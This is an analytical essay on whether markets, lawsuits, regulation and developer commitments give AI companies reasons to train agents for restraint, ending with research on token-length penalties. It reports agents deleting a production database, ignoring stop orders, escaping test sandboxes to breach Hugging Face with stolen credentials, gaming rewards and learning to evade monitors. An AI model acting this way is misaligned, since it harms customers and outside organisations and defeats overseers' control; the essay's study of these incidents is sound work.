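Railway responded within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company had recovered all the data. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data, but Crane himself confirmed the recovery. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

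Railway also changed its product. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, and Abdelwahab announced that the same delay now applied to programs that sent the command directly. He added that Railway had also delayed the deletion of backups and would reconsider how it presented the different levels of access to customers. Railway's 1 May product announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), linked the change to an agent that had deleted a production database. Cooper said the improvements were already in development, so the accident may have only hastened them.

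The two companies that supplied the agent made no comparable response. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) around the end of April. Leib attributes the new safeguards to Cursor, but the announcement he cites describes Railway's safeguards. Either company may have made changes without announcing them, and Anthropic could have added similar situations to its training.

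It is also hard to find a loss that reached Anthropic. The visible losses fell on PocketOS, the rental businesses and Railway. Crane had been paying for what he called the most expensive tier, and he told ABC News a few days later that he would still use AI every day. He also had less to sue for because the data was recovered. His post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and some readers may have chosen a different model because of it, but outsiders can't count any lost sales.

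A long supply chain weakens the signal even when everybody complains. Suppose, generously, that each party recovers half of its loss from its supplier. If a driver whose booking vanished loses $100, the rental business bears $50 of it, PocketOS $25, Cursor $12.50 and Anthropic $6.25. Anthropic would also bear a quarter of PocketOS's direct losses. These shares, 6.25% and 25%, are well below the 80% at which the penalty in the earlier example began to break even, though customers who also complained about unfinished work would lower that threshold.

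Publicity may have mattered as much as being a paying customer. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked for help in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletions by this route were immediate and permanent. PocketOS, whose post was widely read, got its data back, and the change to the product followed. It isn't clear from the thread whether an agent was responsible for the earlier deletion, and there may have been technical reasons for the different outcomes.

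### Undo buttons instead of restrained agents

Customers can get protection from agents without buying it from the model's developer. Crane's proposals were mostly for companies like Railway: confirmation steps an agent can't complete by itself, credentials limited to certain operations, and backups stored elsewhere. He argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the surrounding systems have to enforce the rules. After reading his post, a Railway customer asked about the company's plans in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another participant said they had added another backup.

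Protection of this kind reduces what a customer would pay for a restrained model. If an undo button recovers nine tenths of the losses in the break-even example, only half a cent of loss per task remains, and no customer would give up four cents of work to prevent it. The developer could then drop the impact penalty without upsetting anyone. Relying on the undo button instead of the penalty may be sensible when the button is cheap and reliable.

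In a later incident, in May 2026, a Railway customer complained in danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) that Railway's own assistant had erased a database while trying to repair it. Railway's automated support account replied that the screenshots showed the change as "discarded", so it had never taken effect. If that is right, the agent proposed the deletion, but the platform protected the customer by holding it for review.

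But an undo button only covers what the company offering it can reverse. Railway can delay the deletion of its own volumes, but it can't recall an email an agent has sent or take back a password it has revealed, and it has no control over files on a customer's laptop. Customers would have to buy a separate safeguard for each of these, so there is still some demand for an agent that needs fewer of them.

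### Signs of demand

Companies that sell agents clearly think that restraint attracts customers. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems, and notes that Cursor's best-practice advice emphasises human approval for sensitive operations. Cursor also offers a mode in which the agent is supposed to only read until the user approves its plan. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in that mode, after an agent had carried on despite being told not to run anything. If customers can't tell whether an agent is actually restrained or only advertised that way, a company can win the sale without paying for the training.

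Crane's purchase suggests that some customers deal with this uncertainty by treating price and general ability as signs of safety. He stressed that PocketOS had used the flagship model rather than a cheaper one, because he expected vendors to tell him that he should have bought a better model. A developer can charge such customers more for a capable model without improving its restraint, so a high price doesn't show that customers are paying for the model's impact penalty.

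Customers also ask for fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the company's coding model in February, describes how OpenAI first offered its cloud-based coding agent without internet access. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. OpenAI now lets them choose which websites the agent can reach for each project. On a user's own computer, the agent normally runs in a sandbox that limits what it can change, but the user can approve commands outside it.

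These requests count against blanket caution, but they are compatible with permission restraint. A user who carefully chooses which websites an agent can visit presumably wants it to visit only those. Customers may therefore pay more readily for an agent that respects their settings than for one that is cautious regardless of them. Some will choose very loose settings. A reader's comment on the Tom's Hardware report describes programmers who let their agents confirm everything automatically so that the work never has to wait for their approval.

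Better evidence would be a price difference between two agents that are equally capable but differ in restraint, or a survey with a stated method in which buyers chose between them. Both kinds of evidence are scarce. Procurement contracts could also create demand for restraint if they capped the rate of unauthorised actions in an agreed test, because a developer whose model failed would lose the sale.

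Insurers could also offer lower premiums to companies that use restrained models. An insurer sees the accidents of many customers, so it could in principle notice a difference that no single customer would. But it would need enough claims for each model, and developers replace their models often. An insurer might well require backups, limited credentials and human approval instead, because these are easier to inspect than the effects of a training reward. Its customers would then buy more safeguards around the agent, and the developer might see no change in demand for restraint in the model itself.

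### Stopping an agent to redirect it

Interruption restraint is useful in ordinary programming. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file wants to stop it, explain the mistake and let it continue. OpenAI presents this as a feature of GPT-5.3-Codex, which users can steer "much like a colleague" while it works, without the model losing the context of the task. An agent that ignored such corrections would waste its user's time and tokens on unwanted work.

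In the laptop example, only a heavy penalty made it worthwhile for the agent to stop. But a user who has called off a job no longer wants it finished, so a developer that trains its agent to satisfy users has no commercial reason to reward finishing it. For everyday corrections, the developer gives up little by training for interruption restraint, and the product improves. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to reverse changes that a user makes during a task, which suggests that the company sees value in this kind of cooperation.

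Customers who want agents they can redirect probably also want agents they can stop. OpenClaw kept deleting a researcher's emails after she, its user, told it to stop, and few people would knowingly choose an assistant that behaved like that. But an agent trained on outcomes can still complete the job and earn a reward after being redirected, whereas it can't after being stopped. Its willingness to be redirected is therefore poor evidence that it will stop when told.

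Customers have less reason to care whether a model accepts a shutdown ordered by its developer or by a government. A business that uses an agent to answer its customers loses that service when the model is shut down. Some customers would still want the developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but they are more likely to notice an hour of lost service than an emergency shutdown mechanism that nobody has needed yet.

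Customers do not see retraining, but developers have a direct commercial reason to want a model that accepts it, even if no customer asks for this. A model that resisted correction would be harder to improve and sell. The incentive to prevent resistance is strongest when the resistance disrupts ordinary product development. A model that resisted only in rare circumstances, or appeared to cooperate while keeping its old behaviour, could keep selling well as long as nobody noticed.

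### Harms outside the sale

Sometimes the customer benefits from the agent's lack of restraint. If an agent takes another team's cloud credits, as it could in the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the user gets the job done and the other team bears the loss. A user who doesn't know about the shortcut will see a more capable agent, and an unscrupulous one may prefer it even after finding out. Customer demand then gives the developer a reason to weaken permission restraint.

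The same problem arises between companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim had not hired them to do anything. It publicised the attack, but it had no contract for those agents that it could decline to renew. An undo button or careful settings chosen by the agents' user wouldn't have protected it either. Some customers may avoid a developer after such an incident because they dislike what happened or fear being next, but only if somebody discovers the attack, traces it to the model and tells the public.

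There is also a limit to what even the most careful customer will pay for restraint. A company worth $1 million can lose at most $1 million, whether its agent causes $1 million of damage or $1 billion. It has no financial reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to cause the larger accident, so suppliers can't charge it more for one. The damage an agent could cause most exceeds what the customer could lose in the catastrophes that Tsoy's model excludes.

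## The case that law, liability and developers' commitments can pay

The market gives a developer little reason to care when its agent damages the system of someone who never bought the agent. A third view holds that the law can give developers a reason by making them pay damages or fines, and that some developers will accept the cost of restraint even if nobody forces them to. Events in 2026 tested both claims. Agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of outside organisations, and the two companies, several US states and a non-profit had to decide how to respond.

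### Intrusions by agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a way onto the internet, picked up login details that other people had exposed, and used them to enter Hugging Face's live systems in search of answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

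OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run. Impossible tasks probably also contributed during the cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their office tasks.

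Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told it had none. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames weak containment and monitoring, but its preliminary view is that the models were also willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and explained away signs that the systems were real.

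Anthropic's researchers then tested whether flawed training could produce such behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments in which an agent could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is stronger evidence than the office-task experiment that rewards can teach an agent to exceed its permissions, because the researchers changed the training and compared the results. But they chose only flawed environments, which should make up a much smaller proportion of an ordinary training run.

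Neither company's account gives the cost of its incidents. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and security investigators, rebuilt part of its own infrastructure, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model. The agents had also taken over some of OpenAI's internal systems, and a developer bears all of the harm to its own systems. But OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data, so the customers who might have punished it had lost nothing.

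There were many more outside victims than the early reports suggested. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Suing the developer

A victim can recover money only if it notices the intrusion, finds out whose agent was responsible, sues and wins. Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack when it announced it on 16 July, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The companies had connected their investigations partly because both had found the same stolen credentials. A smaller victim, or a less forthcoming developer, might never have made the connection.

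These steps can reduce the borne share quickly. Suppose, with invented odds, that victims identify the developer in half of all cases, sue in half of those and win half of the suits, recovering their full losses. The developer then pays for 12.5% of the harm. The impact penalty in the earlier example needed a borne share of 80% to break even, so courts would have to award winning victims an average of 6.4 times their losses. The law can make up for undetected cases by setting penalties that exceed the harm.

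Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised access to computers. It relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers and users of an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit is "completely without merit".

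The ban on that defence matters especially for agents, because a developer could otherwise say it never ordered the break-in. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and LASST also has to explain why it can sue over an attack on another company. It says it spent its own staff time and resources dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, and it calls OpenAI's "externalizing the harms" of its decisions an unfair business practice. This legal claim is close to the sceptic's fourth premise. But private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law can win court orders and the return of money, not damages, so even a victory might not make OpenAI pay for what Hugging Face lost.

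Hugging Face hasn't joined the suit. Its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies worked together on the response. Hugging Face may also have had little to gain by suing. It found that the agents had accessed only five customers' datasets, so its losses may have been mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems.

States have more power to make a developer pay, and they can sue without being victims themselves. On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that organisations connected to the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents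 more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, and that the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has ruled on his claims.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company told the Associated Press that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

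The amount at stake in California depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, and if each action is a violation, the total is $88 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but those would be hard to calculate because the research model was never on sale.

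A court order could matter more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it develops models whether or not the change pays for itself. That would limit the freedom that the sceptic's first premise assumes. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, has asked for such an order. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

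But the easiest court order to write and enforce would cover containment and monitoring, which are also the focus of Bonta's complaint. A judge can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a training reward gives enough weight to permission restraint. Better containment would protect outsiders during testing, but like Railway's undo button, it would also weaken the case for an impact or authorisation penalty.

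### Fines, reports and audits

Regulators can penalize a developer without waiting for a victim to sue. The European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both set maximum fines in advance. The table compares these maximums with the penalties that the two states are seeking. The Florida figure comes from PPC Land (2026).

| Source of the charge | Date | Amount | What the developer must have done |
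|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's lawsuit | Filed 1 June 2026 | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and profits | Sold an unsafe product or misled the public about it |
| California's lawsuit | Filed 16 November 2026 | $2,500 per defendant per violation, plus profits | Misled the public or endangered it through unsafe testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Broken the rules for general-purpose models |
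| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Failed to file required reports or made false statements |

The EU fine is the largest and the least limited to reporting failures. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks as well as report them, so the European Commission could in principle fine a company for releasing an agent with too little restraint. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million.

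Even this may not be enough to preserve a penalty. With a borne share of 10%, the impact penalty in the earlier example cost the developer $0.035 per task, or about $128 million a year at ten million tasks a day. If avoiding a $600 million fine were the only reason to keep the penalty, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of that fine by about 21 percentage points to justify its cost. A developer is unlikely to expect that large a reduction from one term in the reward, when it could show the Commission its monitoring and test results instead.

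The Act may not apply to the July attack. It generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents' activity came from a model that OpenAI had no plans to sell. The law is therefore better suited to agents that customers use than to the experimental agents that did the most publicised damage in 2026.

New York's law mostly requires reports, and its fines are too small to affect how a large company designs its training. But reporting can raise the borne share indirectly, by helping victims identify the developer. In the lawsuit example, victims did so in half of cases. If a reporting duty raised that to nine in ten, the borne share would rise from 12.5% to 22.5% without any change in the courts. This works only if the reports reach the victims or someone who will tell them.

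Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit costs the developer the same whether its agents behave well or badly, so it doesn't raise the borne share by itself. Its effect depends on the commitments the auditor checks the developer's conduct against. If a developer has publicly stated that it penalises unauthorised actions in training, an auditor could find out that it has stopped, but a developer that has promised only to "manage risks" can remove the penalty and still pass.

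The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has an open inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, although Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. So far it has taken up the companies' lawyers' time but has not set a financial penalty for an agent's unauthorised actions.

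Laws that punish broken promises give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. Bonta's suit relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that its testing was secure, and a company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies gave up some development time after the July incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026). Much of the work on its next model family, Astra, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said this work would resume once it met stricter security requirements, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new environments first.

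The August measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run used a configuration error to reach the internet, and California alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

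For several weeks, Anthropic paused the riskier training environments for its unreleased models. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company told Axios that the pause gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

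The companies accepted these costs at a time of intense competition, though no law required them to. But they also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that can escape from a test can damage the developer's own systems, and another attack on an outside company would have brought more lawsuits. OpenAI has already used its restraint as a legal defence, responding to the LASST suit by pointing out that it had slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

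That model was apparently GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, said in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the most relevant of the sacrifices, because the company gave up sales over a lack of permission restraint. It might soon have lost some of those sales anyway if customers had found that the agent ignored their instructions, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI was being generous.

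A minimum standard for release can make a restraint penalty more valuable to a developer. In the break-even example, the developer lost four cents of work per task by training its agent to be careful. If the careless version can't be sold, the careful version is worth its whole revenue. As long as OpenAI enforces a standard for permission restraint, its researchers have a strong reason to train for it. But the company sets that standard itself and can lower it, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when a rival releases a similar model first.

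The better evidence of voluntary restraint comes from before the July incidents, when neither company faced this publicity. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its reward. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them. At about the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. These decisions had some commercial value, because the security work protected the company from theft and a model that cheats is a worse product. But Anthropic gave up training time and feature work immediately, in return for benefits that were uncertain and hard to measure.

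### Promises that depend on rivals

In the same month that it discarded three days of training, Anthropic withdrew a broader pledge to stop training if it couldn't ensure that its safeguards were adequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable models. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer includes it.

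The blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (gu-log, 2026) paraphrases the company's reasons for abandoning that promise. Anthropic had hoped that its example would lead other companies to make similar commitments and governments to pass laws. OpenAI and Google did publish similar policies, but no other company promised to stop training, and the US government pushed for less regulation. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't be the only company following such a rule. It replaced fixed thresholds with a roadmap of safety targets, which it describes as public goals, not commitments. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

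The sceptic would predict something close to this, since the company dropped the promise that could have cost it the most and cited competition as a reason. Yet a few months later it paused some of its training without the pledge in place. It may have been willing to do so because a pause of a few weeks in some environments has a limited cost, whereas an unconditional promise could oblige a company to stop for years while its rivals continued.

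A rule that applied to every developer would change this calculation. Suppose half of the impact penalty's four-cent cost per task comes from customers who switch to less careful rivals. If every rival had to use a similar penalty, those customers would have no such rival to switch to. The cost would fall to two cents, and the break-even share would fall from 80% to 40%. A common rule can therefore keep a penalty in use without making anyone pay more for the harm. In its August post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development across the industry. Such a mechanism would work in this way.

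The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that keeps to it can't be sure that its rivals will too, so the accord does little to reduce the cost of restraint. An auditor may still find problems that the company would have missed or kept quiet.

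### Penalties in the training reward

A company can delay a release and then train the next model on the same reward. Most of the events of 2026 were delays or improvements in containment, so they provide no direct evidence of whether restraint penalties last. Two sets of changes did affect training.

OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack include the closest thing to a penalty. The company says it is adding "alignment reward models" throughout its reinforcement learning. These models score an agent's behaviour during training to discourage unsafe actions, so they could act as the authorisation and impact terms in the reward. OpenAI also says it is setting thresholds of misbehaviour at which it will intervene, either during a training run or before the next one.

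Many of these methods were in development well before the attack, and OpenAI is now applying them more widely. This suggests that the company already valued them but had not used them widely or effectively enough to prevent the behaviour. It hasn't said how much weight they carry relative to completing the task. The plan is weak evidence that the methods will last, because OpenAI announced it a few weeks after a public embarrassment, and only later models can show whether they do.

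Anthropic has mostly worked on the task score. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairing them. Such repairs can partly replace a penalty. If an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task by breaking into another system, and 0 for giving up, the authorisation penalty must exceed 1 point to discourage the break-in. If the repaired task awards nothing for a break-in, even a small penalty is enough. Anthropic has since said it is still repairing or removing such environments and is expanding its alignment training.

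Keeping a term in the reward doesn't guarantee that it works. One of Anthropic's rewards was meant to encourage honesty, and Mythos Preview gamed it by adding excessive disclaimers. Penalties for bad behaviour can also fail, because a model may learn to hide the behaviour from whatever detects it. Anthropic had to modify the monitor in its training environments to avoid teaching models to evade it.

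Repairs to the task score probably have a good chance of lasting, because customers also benefit from them. A programmer doesn't want an agent that makes the tests pass by tampering with them. If Anthropic is still repairing its environments in a few years, the sceptic can reasonably say that the repairs were good business.

One of OpenAI's planned measures would be harder to explain in this way. The company intends to train its models more extensively against actions that cause "external harms", especially when the models can reach other people's systems. Much of the benefit will go to organisations that aren't OpenAI's customers, while customers may notice only that the agent sometimes declines to finish a job. If OpenAI keeps this training through several more generations of models, after the lawsuits have ended and the press has lost interest, the sceptic's argument will be much weaker.

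## Do developers gain when models use fewer tokens?

The sceptic's argument depends on finding one penalty that pays for itself without help from customers, courts or the company's own ethics. The token penalty easily did so in the hypothetical break-even example, because it sharply reduced inference and lost hardly any completed tasks. Published experiments provide real figures for both effects. It is harder to establish whether the developer keeps the savings, because that depends on what the customer pays for.

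### How training rewards a short answer

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that outcome training gives a correct answer the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. Another round of checking can therefore only help, and models trained this way often write thousands of tokens.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the reward for correct answers and left wrong ones at zero:

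$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{\ell-\mu}{s}\right) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question. The sigmoid $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and below 1, and a higher value favours shorter answers more strongly.

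Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly three times, in 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The mean length is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 816, so the shortest answer is 1.22 standard deviations below the mean and the longest is 1.22 above it. The sigmoid turns these distances into 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. Each value is multiplied by $\alpha$ and subtracted from 1, which gives scores of about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. A wrong answer scores 0, even if it is only 50 tokens long. Because the sigmoid stays below 1, the penalty is always less than 0.2, so a correct answer of any length scores higher than any wrong one.

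The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. If the model gave only those three correct answers, the shortest scores 0.08 above the average of the other two and the longest 0.08 below, so training favors brevity. If the model also gave a wrong answer, the longest correct answer scores 0.23 above the average of the others and the shortest 0.37 above, so training makes all three correct answers more likely, even the longest. The pressure to be brief is therefore greatest on questions the model already answers reliably, where thinking less is least likely to cause errors.

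Still, a model can lose accuracy under this reward. Suppose it answers 92 of 100 questions correctly when it thinks at length and 85 when it thinks briefly. With the scores above, brief thinking averages 0.81 and long thinking 0.78, so training may favour brief thinking even though it is wrong more often. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives a similar result for a fixed penalty on every token. If accuracy rises with length up to some point, the reward is highest where the accuracy gained from another token just offsets the penalty, and that length is shorter than the one at which accuracy peaks. Arora and Zanette's own analysis is more optimistic, but it concerns an idealised model that can produce a correct answer to every question.

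Cruder penalties can do more damage. If a developer subtracts points for exceeding a token budget, a model that is stuck on a question scores best by giving up early, because it avoids the penalty and was unlikely to earn the point anyway. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies this incentive and counters it by also penalising wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

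Developers of agents have to count more than the tokens the model generates. The search agent in *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) is trained with a length penalty and a separate reward for answering correctly with few searches. This reward counts for less on questions the agent often gets wrong, so that the agent doesn't skip searches it needs. The agent's token count also includes the search results, which the developer pays to have the model read.

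### What brevity does to accuracy

Arora and Zanette tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model used about 50% fewer tokens on primary-school maths with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on a harder set with accuracy down by one point, and 16% fewer on a competition paper with accuracy slightly up. The method takes less work to add than most product features, since it requires changing only a couple of lines in an ordinary training program, and 100 training steps were enough.

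NVIDIA researchers later obtained much larger cuts with a simpler penalty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens and gave zero reward to any that had not finished. Earlier attempts at truncation had reduced accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the training algorithm instead of the penalty. When they used truncation with a standard algorithm, accuracy on a competition test kept falling. At the start of training, nearly half the questions earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, mostly because every attempt reached the token limit, and the model learned nothing from those questions. The researchers fixed the problem by measuring rewards against the whole batch of questions, loosening a limit that had suppressed words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and skipping questions on which every attempt got the same reward.

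With these changes, average output fell by 77% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 69% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and accuracy rose on all five maths benchmarks. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4% for the smaller model and from 55.4% to 55.6% for the larger. The larger model took 24 seconds per answer, down from 93.

These gains aren't proof that thinking less makes a model more accurate, because the models also received several hundred steps of extra maths training, which could have raised their scores even without a penalty. A stronger 8-billion-parameter model had less to learn from the same kind of public data. Its output fell by 55%, but its AIME score also fell, from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers recovered the lost points by adding only part of the parameter change to the original model, but this reduced the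 cut in output to 46%.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares versions of the same model that received equal amounts of training and differed only in the method and strength of length control. In many of the tests, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with a length penalty, averaging about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without one, averaging more than 12,000. For another model, the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

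They also found a reason why longer answers can be worse. They sampled many answers to each question. As the answers got longer, the most common one was right more often, but individual answers varied more widely around it. A customer who runs a model once may therefore do best with moderate reasoning, while one who runs it many times and takes the most common answer can still gain from more.

Researchers disagree about how to train models to use fewer tokens. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports that explicit length penalties made training collapse because they penalize even the tokens a model needs to reach the answer. Its method instead gives the model several problems to solve within one fixed token budget, so tokens used on one problem are unavailable for the next. Liu and colleagues, however, got several kinds of explicit penalty to work after fixing the training algorithm.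 Truncation, like a shared budget, doesn't penalize tokens below a limit, which may be why such a crude method performs so well.

The remaining savings may be smaller. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) adjusted a training method that already penalised length token by token. They raised the penalty for repeated sentences and lowered it for passages of reasoning. Their models gave answers 3.1% shorter than models trained with the original method, and accuracy was about 62% for both.

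Most of these experiments used small models on maths problems, where a program can check the answer and a short solution does no harm. An agent that edits a company's files may need to read more before it acts. The efficiency penalty in *Synthesize and Reward* improved an agent's work, but it still allowed the agent many tool calls.

### Moonshot's penalty from model to model

Experiments show that a developer could keep a token penalty while giving up little. Following one company through successive models helps show whether a developer has done so. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the parameters of its Kimi models and unusually detailed accounts of their training.

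The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (January 2025) describes a length reward. A correct answer gets between 0.5, if it is the shortest sampled for that question, and −0.5, if it is the longest, with the value falling linearly as length increases. A wrong answer gets the same value as a correct one of that length if the value is negative, and 0 otherwise. With answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, correct ones would get 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and wrong ones 0, 0 and −0.5. Moonshot multiplied these values by a weight and added them to the ordinary reward. Its main stated reasons were that long reasoning is expensive during both training and use, and that people often don't like it.

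Six months later, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) described replacing the sliding scale with a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. Training cut off and penalised any answer that exceeded the maximum. The report again cited cost, stating that outside reasoning tasks, the benefits of longer answers "often do not justify" the inference cost.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) also describes a reward for staying within a token budget. Moonshot had found that models trained under rigid limits often couldn't use extra tokens on hard problems that needed them, and fell back on short reasoning. Its solution, called Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a budget, which Moonshot sets from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. This budget applies only to questions the model already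 answers well enough. In the other phase, the model can write up to the full limit. Tested on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

The three reports cover 13 months, and each describes some form of token penalty. This is good evidence that the penalties last, though the formula changed every time. Those changes also support the sceptic's second premise, that developers reconsider penalties from model to model. The penalty in k1.5 could slow early training, so Moonshot began without it and added it later. Toggle reduced the damage that rigid budgets did to hard reasoning. In both cases the company found that the penalty hurt performance and redesigned it instead of dropping it.

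The K2.5 report describes no comparable reward term for an agent's side effects. The rewards it describes cover correct results, token budgets, various visual tasks and qualities that matter to users, such as helpfulness and strict instruction following. Instruction following may teach some permission restraint, since a user's instructions can include limits. The safety training in the K2 report concerns requests for help with things like violence and fraud, including attempts to trick the model into complying. Moonshot could have trained its agents to avoid damage without reporting it, so the contrast is only suggestive.

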